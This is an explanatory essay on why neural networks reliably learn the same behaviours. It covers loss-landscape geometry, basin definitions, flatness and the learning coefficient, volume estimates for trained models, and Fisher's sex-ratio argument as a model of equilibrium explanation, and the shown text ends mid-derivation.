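# Explaining what neural networks reliably learn by the geometry of the loss landscape

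## What there is to explain when a network learns a behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The smallest networks have a handful of them, and large language models have billions. To train a network, a program repeatedly feeds it examples, measures the error of its outputs, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training again from a different random start produces different parameters, but often a network that behaves the same way. One explanation for this is based on the loss landscape, the surface that gives the error for every possible setting of the parameters. On this view, most starting points and most paths lead to a region where the network behaves that way, so the details of any one run hardly matter. Other explanations start from the history of a run or the mechanisms inside the finished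 network, and they are easily mistaken for rival answers to the same question.

Suppose a team trains the same text classifier ten times, and the runs differ only in their random choices. The classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. All ten networks score about 84 per cent on fresh examples of the usual kind, and nothing in this test distinguishes them. Then the team tries pairs such as "The pilot thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the pilot". Nine networks predict that the second sentence follows, because it contains the same words. The tenth relies on word order and predicts that it does not.

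### Training as movement over a surface

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep-learning system into an architecture (the form of the function), data, a task and a learning rule. A loss expresses the task as a single number that is high when the outputs are bad. The learning rule starts from the initialisation, a set of parameter values usually drawn at random.

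Two parameters are enough to see how these parts work together. Let a network turn an input x into the output vwx, where v and w are its parameters. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, used this network as a miniature of much larger ones, and Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, work through its geometry. The data consist of one example: for the input 1, the output should be 1. Half the squared error gives the loss:

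L(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)²

If v runs from west to east, w runs from south to north, and the loss is the height of the ground, the landscape has two curved valleys, one in the north-east and one in the south-west. Their floors lie at height zero, where vw = 1. The origin is a saddle point, a mountain pass between the valleys at height ½. From there the ground falls towards both valleys and rises to the north-west and south-east.

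Gradient descent walks downhill on this surface. At each step it finds the direction of steepest ascent, the gradient, and moves the parameters the opposite way by an amount that depends on a step size η:

v → v + ηw(1 − vw)
w → w + ηv(1 − vw)

At v = 0.5 and w = 1, the loss is 0.125. One step with η = 0.1 leads to v = 0.55 and w = 1.025, where the loss is about 0.095. Lejay and colleagues show that if the steps are very small, v² − w² keeps its initial value, so the starting point determines exactly where training ends. In this example, it ends at roughly (0.83, 1.20). Training from (−0.5, −1) ends at the mirror image, (−0.83, −1.20).

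Which valley a run reaches depends on the sign of v + w at the start. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the line v = −w as the divide, and only runs that start exactly on that line go to the pass and stay there. Each side of the line is a basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting points from which a given training rule leads to the same region. Because vw = 1 everywhere on both valley floors, runs that reach different valleys end with different parameters but compute the same function, which returns the input unchanged.

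Real landscapes have as many horizontal directions as the network has parameters, so we can draw only a slice of one. Real training is also noisy, because a program usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time (stochastic gradient descent), and the order of the data therefore affects the path. The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, above all the initialisation and the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment that varied these two separately in a 300-million-parameter language model. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both changed from run to run, 0.0076 when only the initialisation changed and 0.0072 when only the data order did. With five runs per condition these figures are hardly distinguishable, but they suggest that changing either one alone produces most of the variation seen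 when both change.

Researchers follow a training run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at points along the path. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) saved 154 checkpoints from each of fifty language-model runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The runs developed in much the same way. Only two stood out in final accuracy, both at the largest size, and they had sudden spikes in the loss during training.

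### Behaviour, mechanism and parameters

A network's behaviour is how its outputs depend on its inputs. Training can determine the outputs for some inputs but not others. The small network above doesn't show this, because its one training example determines its output for every input. A network with two inputs that returns ax₁ + bx₂ does. Suppose that in all the training data both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. The loss is then ½(1 − a − b)², which is zero along the whole line a + b = 1. Gradient descent always changes a and b by equal amounts, so a − b keeps its initial value. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and a run that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). Both networks fit the training data perfectly, but for the input (1, 0), which never occurred in training, the first returns 0.7 and the second returns 0.3.

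The ten classifiers are in a similar position. In ordinary data, a sentence made up of words from another sentence usually follows from it, so a network can reach a low loss by relying on either word overlap or word order, and the loss is nearly the same either way.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of a sentence-pair classifier on top of BERT, a language model that had already learned from general text. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the small classifying layer and in the order of the training examples. On an in-distribution test, with examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On an out-of-distribution test, with pairs that swap subject and object, scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

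The real scores spread over a range, so they divide less cleanly than those in the invented case, and the majority is on the other side. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues sorted McCoy's networks into two clusters in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), and the larger cluster was the one sensitive to syntax. Splits that heavily favour the cruder strategy do occur, though. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Liška and others with 5,000 small networks on a task that required combining lookup tables. Most runs failed to generalise, and a few succeeded.

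Behaviour can also be described in more or less detail. The PolyPythias runs of a given size reached similar accuracy, but their individual answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether two such runs "learned the same thing" depends on whether one means the score or the answers. The behaviour in the ten-run case is narrower than either, because it concerns only how the network responds to two sentences that have the same words in a different order.

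Networks with the same behaviour can produce it through different internal computations, or mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of some internal units with their activity on a second sequence, and looked for the smallest set of units that would make the output follow the second sequence more than 90 per cent of the time. Two units were enough in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

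The significance of this difference is debatable, because the count depends on the threshold, and circuits of two and three units may carry out the same algorithm. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports evidence that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can converge on compact mechanisms that are common to separately trained networks with equivalent behaviour. Mechanisms can therefore be described at different levels of detail too, and a claim that training runs share a mechanism needs to specify the level.

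Training history can leave another kind of internal difference. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) started pairs of small image classifiers from identical parameters, taught them two groups of digits in opposite orders, and then gave them a long phase of identical training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their internal activity still differed measurably. In a follow-up with five pairs, the difference remained after 50,000 shared updates. The matched networks also disagreed on about 3 per cent of individual images, so their overall accuracy had converged but their answers to individual images had not fully done so. These are small networks on an easy task, and networks with different internal activity may still use the same algorithm.

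A network's parameter values implement its mechanism. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the computation. The parameters determine the mechanism and the mechanism determines the behaviour, but many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and a great many parameter settings can implement the same mechanism. Finding that the nine overlap networks have quite different parameters therefore does not show that they differ as classifiers.

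### Three questions about the ten runs

A mechanistic explanation of how one of the nine networks, say run 3, computes its answer would identify the parts that detect shared words and trace how their activity reaches the output. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as a search for the features, circuits and learned algorithms inside trained networks. For the BERT classifiers, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the networks that used syntax and the networks that used overlap were much alike in their early layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. This is only part of an explanation, because it locates the difference without describing either computation.

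One can also ask how training built this mechanism. The answer is a history of the run, and checkpoints are its main evidence. In run 3, they might show that the overlap strategy appeared within the first few hundred steps and lowered the loss so much that little pressure remained to learn about word order. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) describes a real history of this general kind. Models tended to adopt the overlap strategy early and give it up later, while their accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, so a researcher who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the change in strategy.

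Naomi Saphra studies how language models develop during training. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she says that most of her colleagues want to know how a model works, whereas she wants to know why it works that way. Her example is a kind of neuron in image classifiers that responds strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, performance improved, although someone who saw only the finished network would naturally assume it needed them. The neurons may be left over from an early stage of training.

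Neither kind of answer explains why nine runs out of ten ended with word overlap, rather than five or none. The geometric explanation is that the loss landscape is shaped so that most of the starting points and paths open to the runs led into a region where networks rely on overlap. McCoy and colleagues attributed the spread of their results to many equally attractive minima in the loss surface, but did not examine the surface. Juneja and colleagues did, and found that the loss stayed low along the straight line in parameter space between two networks with the same strategy, but tended to rise to a barrier between networks with different strategies. This places the strategies in separate regions, but does not by itself explain why more runs ended in one region than the other. Explaining that would require knowing how the possible starts and data orders divide between the regions. Every run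 also began from the same pre-trained BERT, so the starts in this experiment were already close together.

Here, a network reliably learns a behaviour if the behaviour appears in a stated large share of runs over a stated distribution of seeds and training set-ups. Without that distribution, "nearly all runs" has no definite meaning. The invented team varied only the seed, and a different step size or a larger network might change the split. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the share precisely. For a result of nine out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 99.7 per cent.

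Biologists already separate questions this way. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, what mechanism causes it and how it develops in the individual. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates them for machines. The questions about mechanism and development correspond roughly to the mechanistic and historical questions about run 3, but the question about the count has no clear place among the four.

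These are different questions, so a correct answer to one still leaves the others to be answered. A complete circuit diagram of run 3 would be just as accurate if the other nine runs had all learned word order. The true history of run 3 might depend on an accident in its early batches that no other run shared. A proof that nine tenths of all seeds lead to the overlap region would not establish which layer compares the words or what sent the tenth run elsewhere.

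Two explanations can conflict only if they address the same question. Suppose that all ten runs, whatever their seed, began with the same block of short and easy sentence pairs. A historical explanation of the count would be that the nine networks agree because of this shared opening, while a geometric one would be that they would have agreed after almost any opening. These explanations cannot both be right, and the team can test them by replacing the opening block with other material, training again with many seeds and counting how many networks still rely on overlap.

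## What a basin is and how its size is measured

Anyone who claims that most runs end in the same region of the loss landscape has to say where that region ends and how large it is. Researchers use "basin" for several sets of parameters. It can mean the starting points from which training leads to a given place, the points where the loss is low, or the solutions connected by straight lines along which the loss stays low. These sets often overlap, but one can be large where another is small, so a measurement of one is not evidence about the others without further argument.

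### Three meanings of "basin"

A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which training reaches a solution, so it depends on the training rule as well as the landscape. The formal definition in *The basins of attraction of the global minimizers of non-convex inverse problems* (2020) requires gradient descent to succeed from every point in the set, at every step size below some limit. Gradient descent succeeds if the loss approaches its value at the solution. The parameters need not approach one particular point, because several parameter settings may represent the same solution.

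In simple models the boundary between basins of attraction has an exact formula. For the two-parameter network vwx it is the line v = −w, and *Get rich quick* (2024) derives the corresponding surface for a model with a vector of input weights. Boundaries can also be fractal, with structure at ever finer scales, so a tiny change in the starting parameters can change where training ends. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) maps boundaries by training very small networks from every point of a grid and recording where the parameters go. The change in destination may have little effect on the network's behaviour. In the same study, larger image classifiers, called VGG-12, were trained from a grid of starting points, and all those that did not end at the origin generalised well, with an average test accuracy of 97.6 per cent.

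A low-loss region is a connected set of parameters whose loss lies below a chosen threshold. This definition doesn't depend on training. In the vwx landscape, the two valleys are separate regions for any threshold up to ½, the height of the pass between them, and a single region for any higher threshold. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reserves "basin" for everything that flows towards low loss and calls the low-loss part a "neighborhood", but many other papers use "basin" for both.

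The idea of a linearly connected basin comes from experiments on training noise. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two finished networks in parameter space. The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two networks. They treated barriers below 2 per cent as noise and counted such networks as linearly connected.

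When the copies split at the very start of training, only a small network for handwritten digits passed this test. For all the larger networks, the error along the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, passed if the copies split after 3 per cent of training, and ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, passed after 20 per cent. From then on, training on the data in a different order still changed the final parameters, but the copies ended in the same linearly connected basin. Copies that split later also had less training left in which to diverge, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with a full-length run after the split, and got the same result.

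The result of the linear test depends on the order of a network's hidden units, although that order doesn't affect what the network computes. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) therefore calls two networks "essentially linearly connected" if reordering the hidden units of one of them greatly lowers the barrier.

### How the three can disagree

Even in a landscape with one parameter, the valley that attracts most training runs can have the smaller low-loss region. Suppose the parameter ranges from 0 to 10, with a ridge at 8. To the left of the ridge, a long slope leads down to a narrow trench, where the loss is below the threshold over a width of only 0.1. To the right, steep walls enclose a broad floor with a low-loss width of 1. Gradient descent with small steps cannot cross the ridge, so if the starting points are uniform over the whole range,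 80 per cent of runs end in the trench and 20 per cent on the broad floor. If runs divided in proportion to low-loss width, about 91 per cent would end on the broad floor.

*Why Deep Learning Generalizes* (2022) points out that if one basin is two thirds as wide as another in each of n directions, its volume is (2/3)ⁿ times the other's. With only 100 parameters, the wider basin is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times larger. Small errors in estimated widths compound in the same way, so an estimate of basin volume in a real network can easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

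The vwx network shows that a low-loss region need not be a linearly connected basin. The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both lie on the curved floor of the north-east valley, which joins them at zero loss. They share a basin of attraction and compute the same function. But the straight line between them crosses a barrier at (1.25, 1.25), where the network multiplies its input by about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.16. Something similar happens in large networks. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work that joined independently trained image classifiers by curved paths of constant loss, although the straight lines between them crossed barriers. Those classifiers lie in one basin if a basin is any connected low-loss region, but in different basins if the loss must also stay low along the straight lines between them.

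A straight low-loss line between two solutions also doesn't guarantee that they behave the same way. The solutions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) of the network ax₁ + bx₂ are joined by a line of exactly zero loss, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0.3.

### Flatness and the rescaling objection

Measuring the volume of a region with millions of dimensions is hard, and for a long time researchers measured flatness instead. The usual tool is the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a small displacement d from a minimum θ,

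L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ½ dᵀHd

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. In a direction with curvature h, one can move a distance √(2ε/h) before the loss has risen by ε. The region below that level is then an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to

ε^(n/2) / √(h₁h₂…hₙ)

where n is the number of parameters. Low curvature means a large volume, at least as long as the approximation holds.

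However, two settings can compute the same function and have very different curvatures. On the floor of the vwx landscape, where vw = 1, the eigenvalues of H are v² + w² and 0. The larger eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the network returns its input unchanged at both points.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing the function in any network built from rectified linear units. These units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the function stays the same if one multiplies all the weights going into a layer by a positive number α and all the weights coming out by 1/α. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled in this way to make its largest curvature as high as one likes. So for any minimum that generalises well, there is another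 that generalises equally well and is sharper than any other given minimum.

Rescaling causes the same problem for other definitions of flatness. One uses the largest rise in loss within a small ball around the minimum. Rescaling can move the parameters so close to a setting where a whole layer is zero that the ball includes it. In the vwx network, (0.01, 100) is a perfect solution, but it is only 0.01 away from (0, 100), where the output is always zero and the loss is ½. Another definition, which goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, uses the volume of the connected low-loss region. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a rectified network with one hidden layer, provided that neither layer's weights are all zero, so this definition makes all these minima equally flat. Their proof starts with a small box of low-loss parameters and moves it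 by rescaling. If the two layers have equally many parameters, the box keeps its volume as it moves, and the region contains infinitely many copies that don't overlap. Otherwise, the volume of the box itself can grow without limit.

Dinh and colleagues also showed that changes of coordinates other than rescaling can make almost any chosen minimum flat and another sharp. They concluded that flatness has no bearing on generalisation unless one specifies the parameter space and explains the choice.

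For a question about training runs, though, the parameter space is already fixed as the one in which the program draws its starting points and takes its steps. In the vwx network, training with small steps preserves v² − w², so the starting point determines the curvature on the valley floor, which is v² + w² = √((v² − w²)² + 4). Runs that start with v and w between −1 and 1 therefore end with a curvature between 2 and about 2.24, unless they get stuck at the pass. None of them reaches the solution at (10, 0.1). Dinh's argument shows that flatness is not a property of a function by itself, but it doesn't settle how flat the solutions reached from a particular distribution of starting points are.

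*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights to cancel the effect of rescaling layers. In the vwx network, the curvature along v is w², and w² times v² equals 1 everywhere on the valley floor. This answers the objection about rescaling layers but not the one about arbitrary changes of coordinates.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), a digit classifier kept getting flatter after reaching perfect training accuracy, even though the function it computed stayed the same, so its flatness depended partly on when training stopped. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) acknowledges that studies keep finding a correlation between flatness and good generalisation, but reports synthetic tasks on which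 both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly. It suggests that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, so a sharp solution may be the right one for a task that requires a complex function.

The volume formula also fails when a curvature is zero, because it divides by the square root of the product of the curvatures. The vwx valley floor has one direction with zero curvature, and real networks have many of these flat directions. A common fix is to add a small constant to every curvature, but the essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* objects that this hides what matters most about the landscape. The arithmetic supports the objection. With 1,000 flat directions, lowering the constant from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ raises the estimated volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and nothing in the network determines which constant is right.

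A zero second derivative also does not determine how wide the valley is. A comment on another essay, *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, illustrates this with the one-parameter losses w², w⁴, w⁶ and so on. From w⁴ onwards, the second derivative at the minimum is zero. But the interval where the loss is below 10⁻⁶ is about 0.06 wide for w⁴ and 0.2 wide for w⁶, compared with 0.002 for w².

### The learning coefficient

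Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with such cases by asking how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as the threshold falls. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum value. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. Watanabe defined λ for the whole parameter space, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the region around a single solution. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the permitted error falls. When m = 1, specifying a low-loss setting takes λ more bits each time the permitted error halves.

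Two losses on the square where w₁ and w₂ both run from −1 to 1 illustrate the effect of λ. The first is a bowl, L = w₁² + w₂². The loss is below ε inside a circle of radius √ε, which has area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

The other loss is L = (w₁w₂)². It is zero along both axes, which form a cross. To find the area where |w₁w₂| < √ε, take one quarter of the square and write s for √ε. For w₁ up to s, every value of w₂ qualifies, which contributes an area of s. For larger w₁, only values of w₂ below s/w₁ qualify, which contributes s ln(1/s). Adding these and multiplying by four gives

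V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

so λ = ½ and m = 2. The low-loss areas compare as follows:

| Threshold ε | Bowl, w₁² + w₂² | Cross, (w₁w₂)² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00031 | 0.22 | about 700 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | about 10,000 |

The logarithm appears because the strips along the axes widen towards the crossing. Two strips of constant half-width √ε would cover only about 0.08 at ε = 10⁻⁴. The logarithm can't be derived from the Hessian at the crossing, because all its entries are zero there.

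In the simplest cases, λ can be found by counting parameters. If N_free of a network's N parameters have no effect on the loss, and the loss is quadratic in all the others, then λ = ½(N − N_free). *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats 2λ as an effective number of parameters. The paper adds that λ equals half the rank of the Hessian only if the loss is locally a sum of squares, which is not the case where a solution set crosses itself, as in the example above.

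Lau and colleagues show that λ, unlike flatness, does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the solution. This answers Dinh's objection, but λ is unchanged only because it leaves out the constant in front of ε^λ, and that constant can matter a great deal. When two regions have the same λ, we can't use λ to tell which is larger. In the landscape with the ridge at 8, for example, both valleys have λ = ½ if their floors are parabolas, although one is ten times wider than the other.

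Another difficulty with the limit of vanishing ε is that no real run reaches exactly zero loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define λ at a chosen loss scale, as the slope of log V against log ε there. Their example is L = c²w² + w⁴, with c very small. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the changeover comes at a loss of about c⁴. (The paper prints c^(1/4), which appears to be a slip.) Far above this loss the quartic term dominates and λ is ¼, and far below it λ is ½. If c = 0.01, the changeover is near 10⁻⁸, and at any threshold that matters in practice the valley behaves as though the quadratic term were absent. For a model trained with several seeds, they suggest a threshold about the size of the variation between seeds.

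### Why some solutions are wider than others

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* proposes that some basins are flatter because a network that discards information about its inputs can change its parameters in more directions without changing the loss. The essay defines the behavioural gradient for an input as the gradient of the network's output on that input with respect to the parameters. To first order, a small step perpendicular to this gradient leaves that output unchanged, so a small step perpendicular to the gradients for all k training inputs leaves the loss unchanged. If r of these gradients are linearly independent, a network with N parameters has N − r independent directions of this kind. Since r is at most k, there are at least N − k, and more if some gradients are linear combinations of others.

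Such combinations are likely when a network discards information about its inputs. Suppose the early part of a network has P parameters and produces identical activations for k different inputs. The rest of the network then computes the same output for all k inputs, so their gradients agree in all the later parameters and can differ only in the P early ones. The k gradients therefore span at most P + 1 dimensions. With 1,000 such inputs and 200 early parameters, the inputs impose at most 201 independent constraints on the network instead of 1,000.

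A sentence-pair classifier that relies on word overlap could reduce each pair to a count of shared words in its early layers. Its later layers would then treat all pairs with the same count identically, while a classifier that uses word order has to keep them apart. That would be a reason to expect the overlap solution to have the wider basin, although for the ten invented classifiers this is only a conjecture.

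For squared error at zero loss, the Hessian is built directly from the behavioural gradients and has the same rank r, so fewer independent gradients mean more flat directions. A reader pointed out in a comment that other losses put an extra matrix between the gradients, which breaks the simple formula. Bushnaq and colleagues develop the same idea in more detail, tracing free directions to linear dependence among a layer's activations or among the gradients passed back to it, and to rectified units that switch on for exactly the same inputs.

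Another reader doubted that "information loss" is the right name, since repetitive data alone may make the gradients dependent. For example, in the network ax₁ + bx₂, the behavioural gradient for an input is the input itself. Adding the example (2, 2) to (1, 1) therefore gives a parallel gradient and no new constraint, even though the network has discarded nothing.

The more serious doubt is whether the number of free directions predicts anything. The essay's author tested this on networks with about 20 parameters and 4 data points, and found that it did little to predict which solution training reached. In a later update, larger networks were less likely to reach solutions with extra flat directions, yet generalised more consistently from run to run, and the author admitted to being confused. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* goes further and questions the use of the Hessian altogether.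 The Hessian combines how the outputs respond to the parameters with how the loss responds to the outputs, and the second mainly reflects how far the outputs are from their targets. Its author thinks that only the first has much to do with generalisation, and that it can be studied directly. The comment with the w², w⁴ and w⁶ examples was a reply to this. It defends the intuition about broad basins as roughly correct, but recommends measuring them with λ instead of the Hessian.

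These criticisms seem right about the Hessian, but they do not show that low-loss volume is irrelevant. The experiments on tiny networks are too small and informal to settle whether volume predicts what a network learns. Answering that empirical question requires ways to measure volume in networks of realistic size.

### Estimating volume in real networks

Nobody can compute V(ε) exactly for a large network, but Lau and colleagues found a way to estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained parameters w*, they take many small gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards w*, and record the loss along the way. The estimate is

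λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and an average excess loss of 0.01, λ̂ comes to about 46.

Why this works is easiest to see in a quadratic valley, where the noise pushes the parameters away from w* and the slope pushes them back. The parameters move further in gentle directions than in steep ones, so each curved direction adds the same amount to the average loss however steep it is. Completely flat directions add nothing. The excess loss is therefore proportional to the number of curved directions, and so is λ in the quadratic case.

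Theorists have worked out the true values of λ for deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications, and the estimates matched those values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. No true values are available for ordinary image classifiers and language models, so Lau and colleagues rely on comparing models that differ in only one respect. The estimate also depends on how far the sampling may move from the starting solution. As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, λ for an area is the smallest value at any solution in it. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a small disc around (0, ½) gives λ = ½, while a disc large enough to include the origin gives ¼.

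Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. They take a trained network as the anchor and include every setting they can reach from it in a straight line without a chosen measure rising above a threshold. They mostly use the KL divergence, which measures how much a network's predicted probabilities differ from the anchor's. Limiting the KL divergence is stricter than requiring a low loss, because two networks can make different predictions and have the same average loss. They also weight each setting by its probability under the random initialisation because, as Dinh's theorem would suggest, some regions have infinite ordinary volume. In their digit classifier, for instance, certain pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value.

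The basic procedure picks a random direction, searches for the distance at which the cost reaches the threshold, and averages the nth power of that distance over many directions. Random directions almost always miss the long ones that contribute most of the volume. For example, suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has a half-width of 1 along 500 of its axes and 100 along the other 500. A typical random direction meets the surface at a distance of about 1.4, but a ball of equal volume would have a radius of 10. An estimate from typical directions would be too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the resulting bias. They find those directions using the running averages of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam already computes. The procedure rarely overestimates by much, so they treat the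 largest estimate as the best one.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a network drawn at random from the initialisation distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, has about a 1 in 10^(360,000,000) chance of being within 0.01 nats of KL divergence of the trained model. Such numbers mean little on their own and are more useful for comparisons. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" image classifier, with an added loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. It fitted the ordinary training data but generalised worse than a normal classifier, and its final volume was smaller. Its volume had been larger than the normal classifier's for much of training and fell below it only at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the ordinary validation images and the "poison" set also diverged strongly. In Pythia, the volume shrank steadily as the model learned.

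Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true values. They could not explain why using the full Hessian to choose directions worked much worse than using only its diagonal. As the threshold changed, the volume scaled almost exactly as it would in a quadratic valley, whereas estimates of λ in trained networks usually come out below the quadratic value. They suspect that the choice of KL divergence or the weighting by initialisation explains the difference. The straight-line rule is also a limitation. In the vwx valley, a region anchored at (1, 1) would leave out most of the curved floor.

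### Basins in large language models

For models with billions of parameters, a test that takes less computation is to add random noise to the trained model's parameters and measure how well it still performs. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, using three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They scored general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety as they increased the noise. The scores stayed the same up to a certain distance from the original parameters and collapsed beyond it. The result was the same in nearly every random direction. For the Qwen model's safety score, they calculated with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of directions do not lower the score at a noise level of 0.01 per parameter.

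They then used an optimiser to search for the most damaging direction. All the models lost all the measured abilities at the smallest distance tested along that direction. Both results can hold because random noise is spread over billions of directions, so it moves a model very little along any particular one, including the few that do harm.

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the performance of a model with added noise after its parameters have moved in any direction. For the Qwen model, they use a noise level of 0.003 and a safety score of 0.9, and the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 once the parameters have moved about 0.004. Random noise at the same level moves them by about 250. The guarantee is weak because it has to hold for the worst direction.

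The basin has a flat floor when each answer is scored as right or wrong, but a smooth slope when the measure is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Part of the flatness must therefore come from the scoring, since a model can become less sure of an answer and still give it. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring does not explain all of the flatness, because inside the basin the wording of the responses often changes while the final answer remains correct. They also found that larger models tolerate more noise and that tolerance grows during pre-training.

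A model's tolerance to random noise doesn't show how likely training is to end in that region. The experiment changes a finished model and tests it without further training, so it measures something close to a low-loss region, using benchmark scores instead of the training loss. In the landscape with the ridge at 8, a network on the broad floor would withstand much more noise than one in the trench, even though only a fifth of the runs would end on the floor. Training also doesn't move in random directions. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on harmful examples for ten steps, its safety score collapsed much faster along that path than under random noise of the same size.

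Measuring attraction means training from many different starts, or disturbing a network partway through training and then continuing. For future work, Scherlis and Belrose propose the more direct approach of estimating the volume of starts around an initialisation that lead to the same final behaviour.

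## Explaining a behaviour by robustness instead of by history

Suppose researchers trained the sentence-pair classifier from thousands of random starts, and 90% of the runs ended in the region where networks rely on word overlap. It isn't obvious that this would explain why run 3 relies on word overlap, because run 3 had one start and followed one path, and the finding is mostly about other runs. Elliott Sober defended explanations of this form in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). An equilibrium explanation accounts for an outcome by showing that a wide range of starting points and paths would have led to it. Sober's best-known example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females.

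### Fisher's account of the sex ratio

Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, published in 1930, does not require a list of a particular population's births and deaths over many generations, as a historical explanation might. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* sets out the algebra, beginning with a simpler argument that Carl Düsing published in 1884.

Suppose one generation contains m males and f females, who together have N offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has N/m offspring and the average female has N/f. With 40 males, 60 females and 120 offspring, that is three per male and two per female. Parents who had more sons than other parents will therefore have more grandchildren, and if the tendency to have sons is hereditary, the share of males will rise. When females are in the minority, parents with more daughters have the advantage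 instead. The selection pressure disappears only when m = f. Düsing's argument uses averages, so it holds even if a few males father most of the offspring. Darwin's 1871 version depended on monogamy, and he withdrew it in 1874.

Fisher added the cost of raising offspring. Suppose that every mother has resources T and spends a fraction p of them on sons, and that a son costs c and a daughter costs d. She then has pT/c sons and (1 − p)T/d daughters, and her expected number of grandchildren is

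(pT/c)(N/m) + ((1 − p)T/d)(N/f)

A mother who spends a fraction p* on sons instead gains

TN(p* − p)(1/(mc) − 1/(fd))

more grandchildren than the others. Once the last bracket is zero, no mother can do better by changing her spending. This happens when mc = fd, or

m/f = d/c

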